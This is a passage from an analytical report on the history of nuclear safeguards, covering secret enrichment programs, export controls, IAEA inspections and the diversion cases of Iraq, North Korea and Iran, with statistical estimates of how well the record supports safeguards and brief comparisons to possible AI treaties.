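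Iraqi scientists did the research at Tuwaitha, where IAEA inspectors regularly counted the fuel of the declared reactors. They got centrifuge designs and parts from German engineers who had worked on Urenco's machines. A German court convicted one of the engineers in 1999. Outsiders learned the scale of the program only in mid-1991, when a defector described it and inspectors with special powers from the Security Council found the equipment. After about nine years, Iraq had made less than a kilogram of enriched uranium, all of it far below weapons grade, though it was installing its first large plant when the war began.

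Libya tried to buy the bomb technology it couldn't make itself. Its Soviet-supplied research reactor stayed under safeguards while, from the late 1990s, A. Q. Khan's network sold it centrifuges, uranium gas and bomb drawings. Khan sold the technology abroad through the dealers and workshops in several countries that he had first used to supply Kahuta. In October 2003 American, British, German and Italian officials stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Two months later Gaddafi renounced the program, which had not enriched any uranium. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004. The government pardoned him and said he had acted alone, which many outside experts doubt.

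The network had also supplied North Korea and, starting in 1987, Iran. One security breach at a Dutch subcontractor in the 1970s thus contributed to enrichment programs in at least four countries.

An Iranian exile group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002. Building it in secret may not have broken Iran's safeguards agreement, because Iran had not accepted the 1992 rule on early design information. Under its older terms, it had to declare a new plant only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material. Iran had clearly breached the agreement in other ways, above all by testing centrifuges with the unreported Chinese uranium from 1991. It put Natanz under inspection after the plant was revealed. In September 2009 it also declared Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom, when it learned that other governments were about to expose the plant.

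Syria's reactor at Dair Alzour had about 25 megawatts of thermal power and closely resembled North Korea's plutonium reactor at Yongbyon. North Korea appears to have helped build it. Israel destroyed it before fuel went in. Syria's only declared reactor was a very small Chinese one with about a kilogram of HEU, so Syria had almost no inspected material worth diverting.

### Could export controls have stopped them?

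R. Scott Kemp, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks governments greatly overrate export controls. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he reviewed the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and found most of them got basic machines working largely on their own. The simple centrifuge is 1950s technology. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had helped develop it as a prisoner in the Soviet Union, rebuilt it at the University of Virginia between 1958 and 1960 with very little help.

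Kemp argues that a weapons program can use many simple centrifuges instead of fewer advanced ones, and that a small centrifuge plant is much harder to spot than a reactor. If he is right, a developing country with ordinary workshops could make bomb material without buying anything that exporters control. The number of nuclear states would then be low mostly because few governments want the bomb, and diplomats should put more effort into keeping other governments from wanting it.

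Brazil and India are evidence for his view, since both developed centrifuges mainly by themselves. But many of the twenty were rich industrial countries, and getting one machine to spin is much easier than running thousands in cascades for years. The governments that pursued a bomb through centrifuges after 1970 nearly all chose foreign designs and parts, which suggests that they didn't find it so easy to build their own. Pakistan began with Urenco's plans, as did Iran, Libya and North Korea, which got them through Khan.

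Their timetables suggest that controls delayed them by years. Iran started centrifuge work in the mid-1980s and did not have 3,000 machines installed until late 2007, some 22 years later. Libya had not succeeded after more than a decade. Pakistan was the fastest, and it did its buying before governments had tightened the rules. American officials still believed that export controls could delay its program and even set it back, though not stop it. An unnamed source told the Christian Science Monitor in 1981 that limits on exports made a country like Pakistan "pay more, take longer" and buy components instead of complete units.

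Sweden paid a measurable price earlier on. It ran a secret weapons program for most of the period from 1945 to 1972, and to get uranium free of foreign conditions the government had a mine developed at Ranstad, whose uranium cost 70% more than imports. (The author of the program's 1953 plan for producing ten bombs in ten years was Sigvard Eklund, who as head of the IAEA later gave the warning about Pakistan.)

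Other things also slowed these programs. The political scientist Jacques Hymans, in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), blames bad management in states where rulers interfere with their scientists. Iran's uranium contained impurities that made it hard to enrich, and sabotage by the Stuxnet computer virus helped put about 1,000 of its centrifuges out of action in 2009 and 2010. Kemp can also point out that Khan's customers wasted time on poor designs and mismatched parts, so foreign help itself held them back. Nobody has cleanly separated these effects. Controls probably delayed states that depended on imports by several years, perhaps a decade, and had much less effect on states with strong engineering of their own.

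The effect of a delay depends on what happens during it. In Argentina, Brazil and Sweden, the government or its policy changed before the country had built a bomb. Pakistan's government remained committed to building one, and by the time the controls were working, the United States had made Afghanistan a higher priority than stopping Pakistan's program.

### What suppliers refused to sell

Kemp studies what states can make themselves, but they can also buy nuclear technology. Eliza Gheorghe, a political scientist at Bilkent University, argues in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019) that when many countries compete to sell it, buyers can play them off against each other to get looser conditions. The great powers can prevent this by organizing suppliers into a cartel, but only if their rivalry is mild enough to let them cooperate. India got CIRUS while suppliers were competing,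 and from 1975 the United States and the Soviet Union worked together in the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

She counts ten states that had acquired nuclear weapons by 2014. Seven did so between 1945 and 1974, two between 1975 and 1990, and one, North Korea, after that. Sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants fell sharply once the suppliers' group existed, and the sales that continued were mostly of reactors under safeguards.

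The cartel went on allowing reactor sales because a buyer can't extract the plutonium from spent fuel without a reprocessing plant. Such a buyer has little to gain by diverting the fuel, whether or not inspectors are counting it. Refusing to sell reprocessing plants may therefore have done as much as inspections to keep the record of supplied reactors clean, and Pakistan's difficulties at New Labs suggest that the two measures reinforced each other.

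Gheorghe's evidence largely misses the illicit trade. She counts sales of whole facilities and treats governments as the suppliers, since firms need their approval to export. Pakistan bought its Kahuta enrichment plant in pieces from private companies, some of which ignored or evaded their governments, so the most important enrichment transfer of the 1970s barely appears in her data. With only three new nuclear states after 1974, it is also hard to separate the effect of the cartel from that of the Non-Proliferation Treaty or American security guarantees, which were spreading at the same time.

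She also expects proliferation to increase again as several great powers compete and find it harder to keep suppliers cooperating. Exporters of AI chips face the same difficulty if rival producers are willing to sell to buyers that others refuse.

### Why hiding usually fails, and when it doesn't matter

In *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation* (2017), Vipin Narang, another political scientist, sorts states by how they pursue a bomb. Hedgers keep the option of a weapon but stop short of building one, while sprinters race openly to build one. Hiders work in secret and hope to present the world with a finished bomb. Sheltered pursuers have a powerful patron that tolerates their program because it needs them for something else.

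Hiding a bomb program is risky because discovery before the bomb is ready invites sanctions or an attack. Iraq, Libya and Syria all tried and failed. South Africa is the clear success, even though its test site was discovered halfway through. Foreign help makes hiding harder, since every supplier, shipper and bank knows part of the secret, which is how the Pakistani and Libyan programs were exposed. Pakistan's program survived because American officials, who knew about Kahuta for most of the time it took to make a bomb there, chose not to press the issue.

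Inspectors were not the first to uncover any of the secret plants in the table, nor most of the small-scale misuse at declared sites. They contributed a great deal once they knew where to look. At Natanz, for example, their questions and samples revealed most of the history.

### From checking declarations to looking for secret plants

Until the late 1980s most governments assumed that any secret weapons work would have to use material diverted from inspected sites, according to the World Nuclear Association. They knew that a state could in theory build a separate, hidden program, but they expected national intelligence services to find it. Inspectors in Iraq had found the declared material in its place on every visit.

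The discoveries of 1991 overturned that assumption. The standard safeguards agreement already allowed the IAEA to make "special inspections" of undeclared places if it had reason for suspicion, but the agency had never used this power to look for a hidden plant. In early 1992 the Board of Governors affirmed that it could, and the agency began to accept intelligence from member states more openly. In February 1993 it requested special inspections of the two disputed North Korean sites, partly on the basis of information from a member state. North Korea responded by announcing that it was leaving the treaty, which showed that a government could treat such a request as an accusation and reject it.

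The IAEA therefore wanted a way to inspect more widely without having to accuse anyone. In 1993 its staff started a project that was meant to take two years. In the mid-1990s they introduced the measures that existing agreements allowed, such as taking wipe samples at declared sites. The other measures needed new legal authority, which the Additional Protocol provided. In states that join it, inspectors can visit places beyond the declared plants at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice if they are already on the site. They need no evidence of wrongdoing to check whether a building is what the government says it is.

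The Protocol has had few real tests since, because the states that ran secret plants mostly did not join until the plants were known. Libya accepted it in 2004, after giving up its program, and Syria never did. South Korea's tiny laser experiment is still the best example of something coming to light through the Protocol.

Iran came closest to a serious test of the Protocol, which it applied voluntarily from late 2003 to early 2006 and again from 2016 to 2021 but never ratified. The first period counts against the Protocol because inspectors did not find the site at Fordow. Work there began in about 2002, according to documents that Israel took from an Iranian archive, though there may have been little to see at that stage. In the second period, inspectors used the Protocol to take samples at several undeclared places and found traces of uranium, but they mostly knew where to look because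 of the same documents.

Those visits suggest that the Protocol helps inspectors follow up leads, but they are weaker evidence that it produces them. Nobody has yet caught a government running a secret enrichment plant or reactor while its Protocol was in force, so there is no way to estimate how often inspectors would catch one.

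## Taking safeguarded material openly: Iraq, North Korea and Iran

The Additional Protocol helps inspectors look for hidden plants, but it helps much less against a government that takes material they have already counted. Iraq ordered its scientists to take such material in 1990, and North Korea took it in 2003. Iran has kept inspectors away from a large stock of near-weapons-grade uranium since June 2025, and nobody outside the country knows for certain whether it has taken any.

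### Detection, deterrence and prevention

Safeguards get credit for three different things. Detection means outsiders find out that material is missing, ideally before it is in a weapon. Deterrence means a government leaves the material alone because it fears the consequences of discovery. Prevention means the government can't take the material even if it wants to, because somebody has shipped it abroad, guards it, or has destroyed the equipment for processing it.

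IAEA inspectors try to detect diversion. A seal on a fuel store is easy to break and is meant to show afterwards that somebody broke it. Inspectors carry no weapons and can't confiscate anything. Whether detection deters anyone depends on how other governments respond, which the IAEA doesn't control. Suppliers can do more to prevent diversion, chiefly by leaving little usable material in the buyer's country. For example, Russia supplies the fuel for Iran's power reactor at Bushehr and has a contract to take the spent fuel back, so the plutonium in it should not pile up in Iran.

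### Iraq's order of August 1990

Iraq's research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, used HEU fuel from France and the Soviet Union. In mid-August 1990, about two weeks after Iraq invaded Kuwait, Iraq's leaders ordered scientists to extract the uranium from this safeguarded fuel and build a bomb with it. The fullest public account is Albright's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (1997). Albright took part in the inspections after the Gulf War and interviewed some of the Iraqis involved.

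General Hussein Kamel, who ran Iraq's military industries and was Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, set a six-month deadline that ran to the end of February 1991. American and UN officials later gave the target as April 1991, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq's Rush to Get Nuclear Bomb for Gulf War Disclosed* (1995).

The table gives Albright's figures for the HEU fuel. The last column is simple arithmetic and does not account for the uranium-235 that the reactors had already burned.

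| Reactor and supplier | Condition of the fuel | Enrichment | Uranium | Uranium-235 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tammuz-2, France | Fresh | 93% | 0.4 kg | 0.4 kg |
| Tammuz-2, France | Lightly used | 93% | 11.9 kg | 11.0 kg |
| IRT-5000, Soviet Union | Fresh | 80% | 13.7 kg | 11.0 kg |
| IRT-5000, Soviet Union | Heavily used | 80% | 13.5 kg | 10.8 kg |
| Total | | 84% on average | 39.5 kg | 33.2 kg |

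Iraq also had about 88 kg of Soviet-supplied uranium enriched to 10%, which it considered later enriching further. This brings the total to 127 kg, the same figure Iraq's National Monitoring Directorate gave in *Iraq's fullfillment of the obligations under section C of UNSCR 687* (1997). The Federation of American Scientists' *Iraqi Nuclear Weapons* quotes a 1992 IAEA report that gives nearly the same amounts for the fresh fuel but puts the uranium-235 in the used fuel at 35.6 kg, which doesn't fit Albright's breakdown.

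The fresh fuel held about 11 kg of uranium-235, less than half a significant quantity. That is probably why inspectors came only about twice a year, since the IAEA generally reserved monthly visits for sites with a full significant quantity of unirradiated HEU. To get a full significant quantity, Iraq would have had to process nearly all of the fuel, including the heavily used Soviet elements, which were the most radioactive and hardest to handle.

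By mid-January 1991 Iraqi engineers had cleared out a French-supplied building for handling radioactive material and installed a small reprocessing line in it. They had finished a trial run without irradiated fuel, cut the ends off one fresh French fuel element, and were ready to start when the allied bombing began on 17 January. The bombing destroyed the building, and Iraq never extracted any HEU.

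The rest of the project was further behind. Iraq wanted to enrich the Soviet uranium from about 80% to 93% in a small set of centrifuges, but the trade embargo had cut off the foreign parts and helpers the work depended on. In December 1990 the engineers expected to start feeding uranium into the centrifuges in July 1991, months past the deadline. The bomb design was also unfinished.

So the six-month deadline was unrealistic. Several inspectors told Albright that Iraq could have had a device by the end of 1991, and perhaps by the middle of the year. The IAEA thought that Iraq could have had enough HEU for one low-yield device by the end of 1991. But the Iraqi scientists estimated that they could not have assembled it before the end of 1992, according to IAEA findings quoted by FAS. These estimates assume that Iraq would have solved its remaining technical problems, and nobody can know whether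 it would have.

### What the inspectors saw in November 1990

A British minister told Parliament in May 1990 that the IAEA had carried out a routine inspection in Iraq in early April (Hansard, 1990). Iraq asked the agency for a public statement about the inspection and had it circulated at the UN as *Inspection de routine en Iraq dans le cadre des garanties de l'AIEA* (UN Security Council, 1990). A government with something to hide can cite a clean inspection as evidence of its compliance.

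Inspectors returned that autumn. On 27 November, more than three months after the order to take the fuel, the IAEA announced that it could account for all the safeguarded material in Iraq. Another minister reported this to Parliament the following week (Hansard).

The inspectors' count was correct because every fuel element was still in place. An article from the Middle East Policy Council reports that Iraqi officials later told UN inspectors they had meant to remove the fuel only after the November visit. Much else in the article is speculative, but this account fits the date the reprocessing line was ready.

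Inspectors could have discovered the plan only by seeing the preparations, and they had no routine access to the building where these were under way. Leslie Thorne, a former IAEA safeguards official, writes in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (1992) that the inspected areas made up not much more than a quarter of the Tuwaitha site. His list of the main inspected facilities doesn't include the converted building. The IAEA has since argued that Iraq could not have carried on most of its secret work at Tuwaitha if inspectors had had the wider access of the Additional Protocol. This is plausible for the reprocessing line, which needed thick shielding and had to be near the fuel, so there were few places to look.

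Without the war, the next routine inspection would probably have fallen in April or May 1991. Iraq planned to process one of its 175 elements a day, so inspectors would have found roughly half to two-thirds of them gone. Even on the faster estimates, Iraq would still have needed some weeks or months to finish a bomb. Detection would therefore have come just in time, but only if Iraq had let the inspectors in.

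The IAEA learned of the plan in August 1995. Kamel fled to Jordan on 8 August, and Iraq responded by handing over many documents and telling UN officials about the project. Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, told the Security Council that the disclosures did not "substantially alter" his view that Iraq's nuclear program was under control. American officials answered that the agency had given Iraq a clean bill of health only a year before.

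Blix was right about the material. The first inspectors after the war found the fuel in May 1991, although the Iraqis had moved some of it to farmland during the bombing. *Nuclear inspections in Iraq*, by Lopez Lizana, Ouvrard and Takats, reports that the IAEA had removed all of it from the country by February 1994. But Blix's critics were also right that the agency had spent four years investigating Iraq with extraordinary powers without learning of the most direct known attempt by any government to take safeguarded fuel.

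### Did anyone ever attempt it?

Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) stated that no country had attempted to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under a comprehensive safeguards agreement. But Iraq had such an agreement, and its leaders ordered the diversion of fuel that had originally contained about 1.3 significant quantities.

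Baker's statement can be defended in two ways. Iraq never removed the uranium from the fuel, and inspectors could account for all of it before and after the war, so in accounting terms no diversion took place. The amount is borderline too. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Iraq Nuclear Overview*, the IAEA thought Iraq could have recovered about 25 kg of HEU. At the fuel's average enrichment, that is about 21 kg of uranium-235, slightly less than the 25 kg in the IAEA's definition.

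Neither defense is very convincing. Baker's word was "attempt", and a government that gives the order, builds the processing line and starts cutting up a fuel element has made an attempt, whether or not it succeeds. Iraq meant to process all of the fuel, so the second defense depends on the losses it expected. Baker's claim is wrong as worded, but it would hold up if he had written that no state is known to have secretly removed a significant quantity from such a facility.

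The Iraqi case also shows that deterrence can fail once a state has little left to lose. The Security Council had imposed a trade embargo on 6 August, before the order went out, and American troops were arriving in Saudi Arabia. If inspectors had reported a diversion, the Council could have threatened little except the war that was already coming, while a bomb might have saved the regime. Iraq denies having considered taking the fuel before it invaded Kuwait. If that is true, the fear of discovery may have protected the fuel through the 1980s, when Iraq still had trade and foreign suppliers to lose. Albright reports strong suspicions that Iraq's plans included the option from the start, but no documents support them.

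### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea produced its own bomb plutonium. It built a reactor at Yongbyon using published information about an early British design, fueled it with uranium from its own mines, and started it in 1986. It also built the reprocessing plant next to the reactor. The main item supplied from abroad was a small Soviet research reactor with Soviet fuel. The IAEA had inspected that reactor since the late 1970s, and nobody has traced weapons plutonium to it.

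North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not bring its comprehensive agreement into force until April 1992. It then declared that it had separated plutonium once, in 1990, extracting about 90 grams from a few damaged fuel rods.

IAEA laboratories tested this claim with samples from the reprocessing plant. Plutonium always contains some plutonium-241, which decays into americium at a known rate. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the amount in a sample shows how long ago the plutonium was last reprocessed. The samples had several different ages, which pointed to separations in at least three years between 1989 and 1991. The plutonium in the waste also did not match the plutonium North Korea had shown inspectors.

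This showed the inspectors that the declaration was false, but not how much plutonium was missing. The amount could have been anywhere from a few hundred grams to about 10 kg. American intelligence thought that North Korea might have removed much of the reactor's fuel during a long shutdown in 1989, which could have given it enough plutonium for one or two bombs. North Korea had separated the plutonium before its agreement took effect, so its offense was failing to declare material rather than diversion in the narrow sense.

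After the IAEA asked for special inspections in February 1993, North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty. It suspended its withdrawal that June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In the spring of 1994, it unloaded the whole reactor core without letting inspectors set aside the rods they wanted to measure. Measuring those rods would have shown whether the core was the original one, so the best remaining evidence about 1989 was lost.

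The greater danger was the unloaded fuel, about 8,000 rods containing roughly 25 to 30 kg of plutonium, or three to four significant quantities. Under an October 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea stopped its reactor and left the rods in storage in return for a promise of fuel oil and two power reactors. IAEA inspectors lived at Yongbyon and watched the rods for eight years. The plutonium stayed in the fuel all that time, mainly because North Korea was benefiting from the agreement.

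In October 2002 American diplomats accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment program, and the oil deliveries stopped soon afterwards. In December North Korean officials removed the seals and cameras and ordered the inspectors out, and the last inspectors left on 31 December. On 10 January 2003 the government announced that its withdrawal from the treaty would take effect the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of the three months' notice in 1993. The other members have never formally settled whether the withdrawal was valid.

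North Korea then reprocessed the rods. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, visited Yongbyon in January 2004 and found the storage pond empty. North Korea tested its first bomb in October 2006.

Detection worked very well in 2002 and 2003. The world knew within days that North Korea was free to use the rods, almost four years before the test. The IAEA's planners worry about whether warning will come early enough, and here it did, but governments had no response ready. The Security Council could not agree on any action in 2003, partly because China opposed it, and the United States was preparing to invade Iraq.

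The origin of the material mattered legally, though it made no practical difference once the inspectors had left. A comprehensive agreement lasts only as long as the state belongs to the treaty, so North Korea could claim that its own plutonium was no longer under any obligation. The Soviet-supplied reactor had an older item-specific agreement, which the comprehensive one had only suspended and which should have come back into force.

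### Iran's enriched uranium

Iran's stock of enriched uranium grew while IAEA inspectors were monitoring it. Iran's 2015 nuclear deal with six world powers limited it to 300 kg of uranium enriched to no more than 3.67%. The United States left the deal in 2018, and from July 2019 Iran exceeded the limits step by step. It began enriching to 60% in April 2021. The IAEA reported about 275 kg at that level in February 2025 and about 409 kg in May, and it estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg when the war began in June. That amount contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities.

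None of this broke Iran's safeguards agreement, which sets no limit on enrichment. The Board's finding of non-compliance on 12 June 2025 concerned the older, unexplained uranium at undeclared sites. The 60% uranium was declared, and inspectors were checking it. No other state without nuclear weapons was enriching uranium to that level, and Iran never gave a convincing civilian reason for producing so much.

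Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its checks when the attacks began and withdrew all its inspectors from Iran at the end of the month for their safety. The IAEA's report of 13 November 2026, whose text the Iranian news site Tabnak has published, describes what followed. Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation on 2 July 2025. In September, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on a procedure for resuming inspections. On 20 November, the Board demanded details about the stock, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement dead the same day.

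Inspectors visited some undamaged sites in the autumn of 2025, including Bushehr and the research reactor in Tehran, according to an Associated Press story, Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. They did not get into the bombed sites. A second war began on 28 February 2026, and more nuclear facilities were hit. The heaviest fighting ended in April, but strikes continued into November. In September the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) describes a visit to Bushehr on 12–15 September as the only one since June 2025. If the Associated Press story is right, it was probably the only one since the second war began.

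As of the IAEA's most recent report, in November 2026, inspectors could not verify the location or condition of the 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, or of another 8,599.6 kg at lower enrichment, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). Grossi wrote that the agency "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion". The IAEA aims to detect a loss of unirradiated HEU within a month, but by then it had not seen this material for 17 months.

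The agency is also worried about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared shortly before the first war. Inspectors had planned to visit it on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began, and they still don't know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds any nuclear material, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* (2026). Grossi said in June 2026 that the "widespread impression" was that the stock, enough uranium for ten bombs, remained near this plant, where it had been before the war. That is weak evidence of its location, but there is no published evidence that it has moved.

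Nobody has shown that Iran has used any of the uranium for weapons. Grossi has said that the stock would be enough for as many as ten bombs, but that having it doesn't mean Iran has a bomb. The IAEA and Western governments think Iran had an organized weapons program until 2003, but Iran denies ever seeking a bomb. The Board could in principle find diversion without evidence of weapons work, but as of mid-November 2026 the agency had said only that it could not rule diversion out.

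### How much of the stock came from imports

The IAEA reports the mass and enrichment of Iran's uranium, not where it was mined, so nobody can give a firm figure for how much of it came from abroad. Iran bought more than 500 tonnes of uranium concentrate from South Africa around 1980, and this fed much of its early production. Under the 2015 deal, it shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia and received about 200 tonnes of natural uranium in exchange. Iran also has its own mines. The unreported shipment from China in 1991 was under two tonnes, too little to matter here.

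As a rough estimate, Iran would have needed somewhat less than 200 tonnes of natural uranium to make all the enriched uranium it had declared by June 2025. This assumes that about half of the uranium-235 is left in the waste during enrichment. Iran had imported several times that amount of uranium, so the whole stock could have come from imports, and some of it very probably did. Iran did the enrichment in its own plants, with centrifuges based on designs sold by A. Q. Khan's network.

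The Russian fuel at Bushehr is Iran's clearest case of supplied material, and inspection has held up best there. Bushehr is the only site on which Iran has given the agency information since the first war. It probably helped that the fuel is enriched to only about 4.5%, that the reactor needs Russian deliveries to keep running, and that neither Israel nor the United States had a reason to bomb it.

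### What suppliers did about it

Governments that supply nuclear goods have four main remedies when a buyer breaks its word. They can stop supplying, ask for their goods back, impose sanctions or use force.

Cutting off supplies works only while the buyer still needs them. The embargo on Iraq delayed its small centrifuge project more than inspections did, because Iraq could not make the parts itself. Cutting off fuel can also give a government a reason to make its own. After 1979 the United States would no longer supply fuel for the Tehran research reactor. When talks about replacement fuel stalled in 2010, Iran started enriching uranium to 20%, saying the reactor needed it. Iran learned most of what it needed to enrich to 60% from that work.

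Many supply agreements give the exporter a right to demand its goods back, and the IAEA's statute lets the Board call for the return of items that the agency has provided. Recovery has worked where the holder was weak or dependent. Taiwan gave up spent fuel in the 1980s because it relied on American protection. Iraq lost its reactor fuel because it had lost a war and the Security Council had ordered the removal. Flying the used fuel to Russia cost $25 million, according to the UN's *U.N. Completes Removal Of Nuclear Material From Iraq* (1994). The removal left Iraq with no HEU to take, which makes it the clearest case of prevention among the three countries. No supplier had a right to demand the return of North Korea's plutonium.

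Sanctions have been better at getting access than at stopping a program. After 1991 the Security Council made the end of Iraq's embargo depend partly on the IAEA's judgment, and Iraqi officials spent years answering the inspectors' questions and complaining that the agency would not certify Iraq's compliance. The Council did not impose sanctions on North Korea until 2006, the year of its first nuclear test, when North Korea had little reason to give anything up. Sanctions on Iran probably helped to bring about the 2015 deal. When European governments brought them back in September 2025, partly because Iran would not account for its uranium, Iran stopped carrying out the Cairo agreement, and the inspectors had less access as a result.

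Allied military action stopped Iraq's project in January 1991, although the commanders did not know the project existed. In 1994 the American government considered bombing Yongbyon but feared that this would start a war on the Korean peninsula. In Iran, bombing slowed the production of new material by destroying or badly damaging the known enrichment plants. But it could not destroy the existing uranium, which Iran can move. It also ended the near-daily inspections that had kept track of that uranium, leaving it unmonitored.

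The attacks may also make inspection harder to restore. Iran refuses to discuss the return of inspectors while the United States threatens its nuclear sites, and accuses the Americans and Israelis of using the IAEA's legal authority as cover for military action. An attack has followed an IAEA finding twice in 18 months. The agency did not order or endorse either attack, and Grossi has condemned attacks on nuclear facilities. But a government deciding whether to show inspectors where it keeps its uranium must now consider who else will learn the location. Grossi has proposed that inspectors return in small technical steps, but Iran had not accepted by 18 November 2026.

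## Whether safeguards explain the low number of diversions

Most states that accepted safeguards never tested them. A government with no interest in a bomb would have left its inspected fuel alone whether or not anybody counted it. Safeguards explain the absence of diversion only where a government would otherwise have taken the material. Those governments are hard to identify, because a government deterred by inspection leaves its fuel alone just as an uninterested one does.

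### Four explanations for the clean record

Governments may have left inspected material alone because they feared detection, or because they never wanted a bomb. Those that did want one may have refused inspection, so their weapons work never involved inspected material. Or they may have had a better way to get bomb material than diverting what was inspected.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see | Cases that fit | Cases that fit badly |
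|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of detection | Governments that want a bomb leave inspected material alone while they have something to lose | Iraq, which left its reactor fuel alone until the UN embargo of 1990 | Pakistan in 1980–83, when inspectors could not rule out a diversion and yet nobody has shown one |
| Few wanted a bomb | Clean records even where inspection is weak | Nearly all treaty members | Iraq, Libya, North Korea |
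| Those that wanted one refused inspection | Bombs come from states outside the treaty | India, Israel, Pakistan, South Africa | Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Syria, which joined and had secret programs |
| A better route | Governments ignore inspected material even when they could take it unseen | Syria, whose declared reactor held about a kilogram of HEU | Taiwan, whose inspected reactor was its best source of plutonium |

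Interest in a bomb is rare even among states with the industry to build one. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Nicholas Miller, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, lists 28 states that had a power reactor running or under construction before 2010 and never pursued nuclear weapons. Several, including Finland, Japan and both Germanys, faced serious threats. Only four of the 28 had seriously considered a bomb.

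Safeguards may themselves reduce the wish for a bomb, though. If inspectors confirm that a rival isn't diverting material from its reactors, a government has less reason to arm against it. Argentina and Brazil accepted joint inspection in 1991 partly to reassure each other. In any count of cases, this effect would look like a lack of interest in weapons, not a success of safeguards.

The states that built bombs outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty had refused to join it. In his 2008 dissertation on nuclear trade, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, Matthew Fuhrmann could not estimate how much treaty membership lowers the chance of acquiring a bomb, because no state had acquired one while a member. He could estimate its effect on starting a weapons program. With one set of program dates, members were about 90% less likely to start one in a given year. With another set, the reduction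 was about 55% and too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Even the larger figure doesn't show that the treaty stopped any state from starting a program, because governments that have already decided against a bomb are the most likely to join.

The better-route explanation partly depends on fear of detection, because inspections can make another route more attractive. It made sense for Pakistan to build Khushab for its weapons plutonium instead of using the KANUPP power reactor mainly because inspectors were watching KANUPP. In Syria and Libya, however, the inspected reactor held so little usable material that the government would have needed another source even without inspections.

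### The cases that could tell them apart

Separating these explanations requires a government that wanted a bomb, or at least the option of one, held roughly a bomb's worth of inspected material, and had or was building the equipment to process it. Only about five governments clearly qualify: Taiwan, Pakistan, Iraq, North Korea and Iran. India could also have reprocessed fuel from its inspected power reactors, but it had uninspected reactors to draw on.

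Of the five governments with both motive and means, Iraq and North Korea moved to use their inspected material, Pakistan and Taiwan came under suspicion without proof, and nobody can verify where Iran's enriched uranium is. Their record is much less reassuring than the total for all states under safeguards.

The timing of diversions is more favorable to safeguards. No government is known to have secretly taken a bomb's worth of material while inspectors were visiting regularly and it still had trade, aid or foreign protection to lose. Iraq acted when it was already under embargo and expecting war. North Korea left its spent fuel in storage for eight years while it was receiving fuel oil, and took it soon after the oil stopped. Iran accumulated about ten bombs' worth of uranium enriched to 60% under inspection, with no sign that any went missing before the first attacks.

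The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between two similar Canadian reactors, one in India and one in Taiwan, whose governments both became interested in a bomb. Nobody effectively inspected India's reactor, CIRUS, and India used it to make a nuclear explosive within 14 years. The IAEA inspected Taiwan's reactor from the start, and Taiwan did not get a bomb in the 15 years it ran. But Taiwan also depended on the United States for its defense, while India had no such protector. Two reactors are too few to show how much of the difference was due to inspection and how much to American pressure.

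### The arithmetic of a small sample

In a 2023 study comparing arms-control verification with possible AI treaties, Baker cites a dataset from Harvard's Belfer Center and names seven states that pursued nuclear weapons while they belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. None of them is known to have secretly diverted a bomb's worth of inspected material. With only seven cases, however, the underlying rate of diversion could still be quite high.

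Suppose that each weapon-seeking member has the same chance *p* of diverting material successfully, independently of the others. The chance that none of the seven does so is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself seven times. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would turn up only one time in twenty:

(1 − *p*)⁷ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/7) ≈ 0.35

The record therefore rules out only rates above about 35% at the conventional 95% confidence level. If one in four weapon-seeking members would succeed in diverting material, there would still be about a 13% chance of seeing no diversions among seven. Getting the bound below 10% would take 29 such states without a diversion, and below 5% would take 59. Miller's data contain only 17 weapons programs since 1954, inside and outside the treaty, so more historical research can't produce a sample that large.

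The bound also depends on what one counts. Iraq and North Korea both pursued weapons as treaty members, so they belong among the seven.

| What counts as a failure | Number out of seven | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret removal of a bomb's worth | 0 | 0% | 35% |
| The same, plus Iraq's attempt | 1 | 14% | 52% |
| The same, plus North Korea's open use of declared fuel | 2 | 29% | 66% |

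Iraq's attempt leaves the number of successful diversions at zero, but it counts as a failure of deterrence because the war, rather than fear of the inspectors, stopped the project. North Korea is also a failure of deterrence.

Adding states outside the treaty that wanted a bomb and had at least one inspected reactor raises the sample to about thirteen. If none of the thirteen diverted material, the upper bound would be about 21%. If the suspicions about Pakistan and Taiwan were both true, the observed rate would be 15% and the upper bound about 41%. Those suspicions concern spent fuel and are old and probably impossible to resolve, but they affect the result more than all the well-documented countries do.

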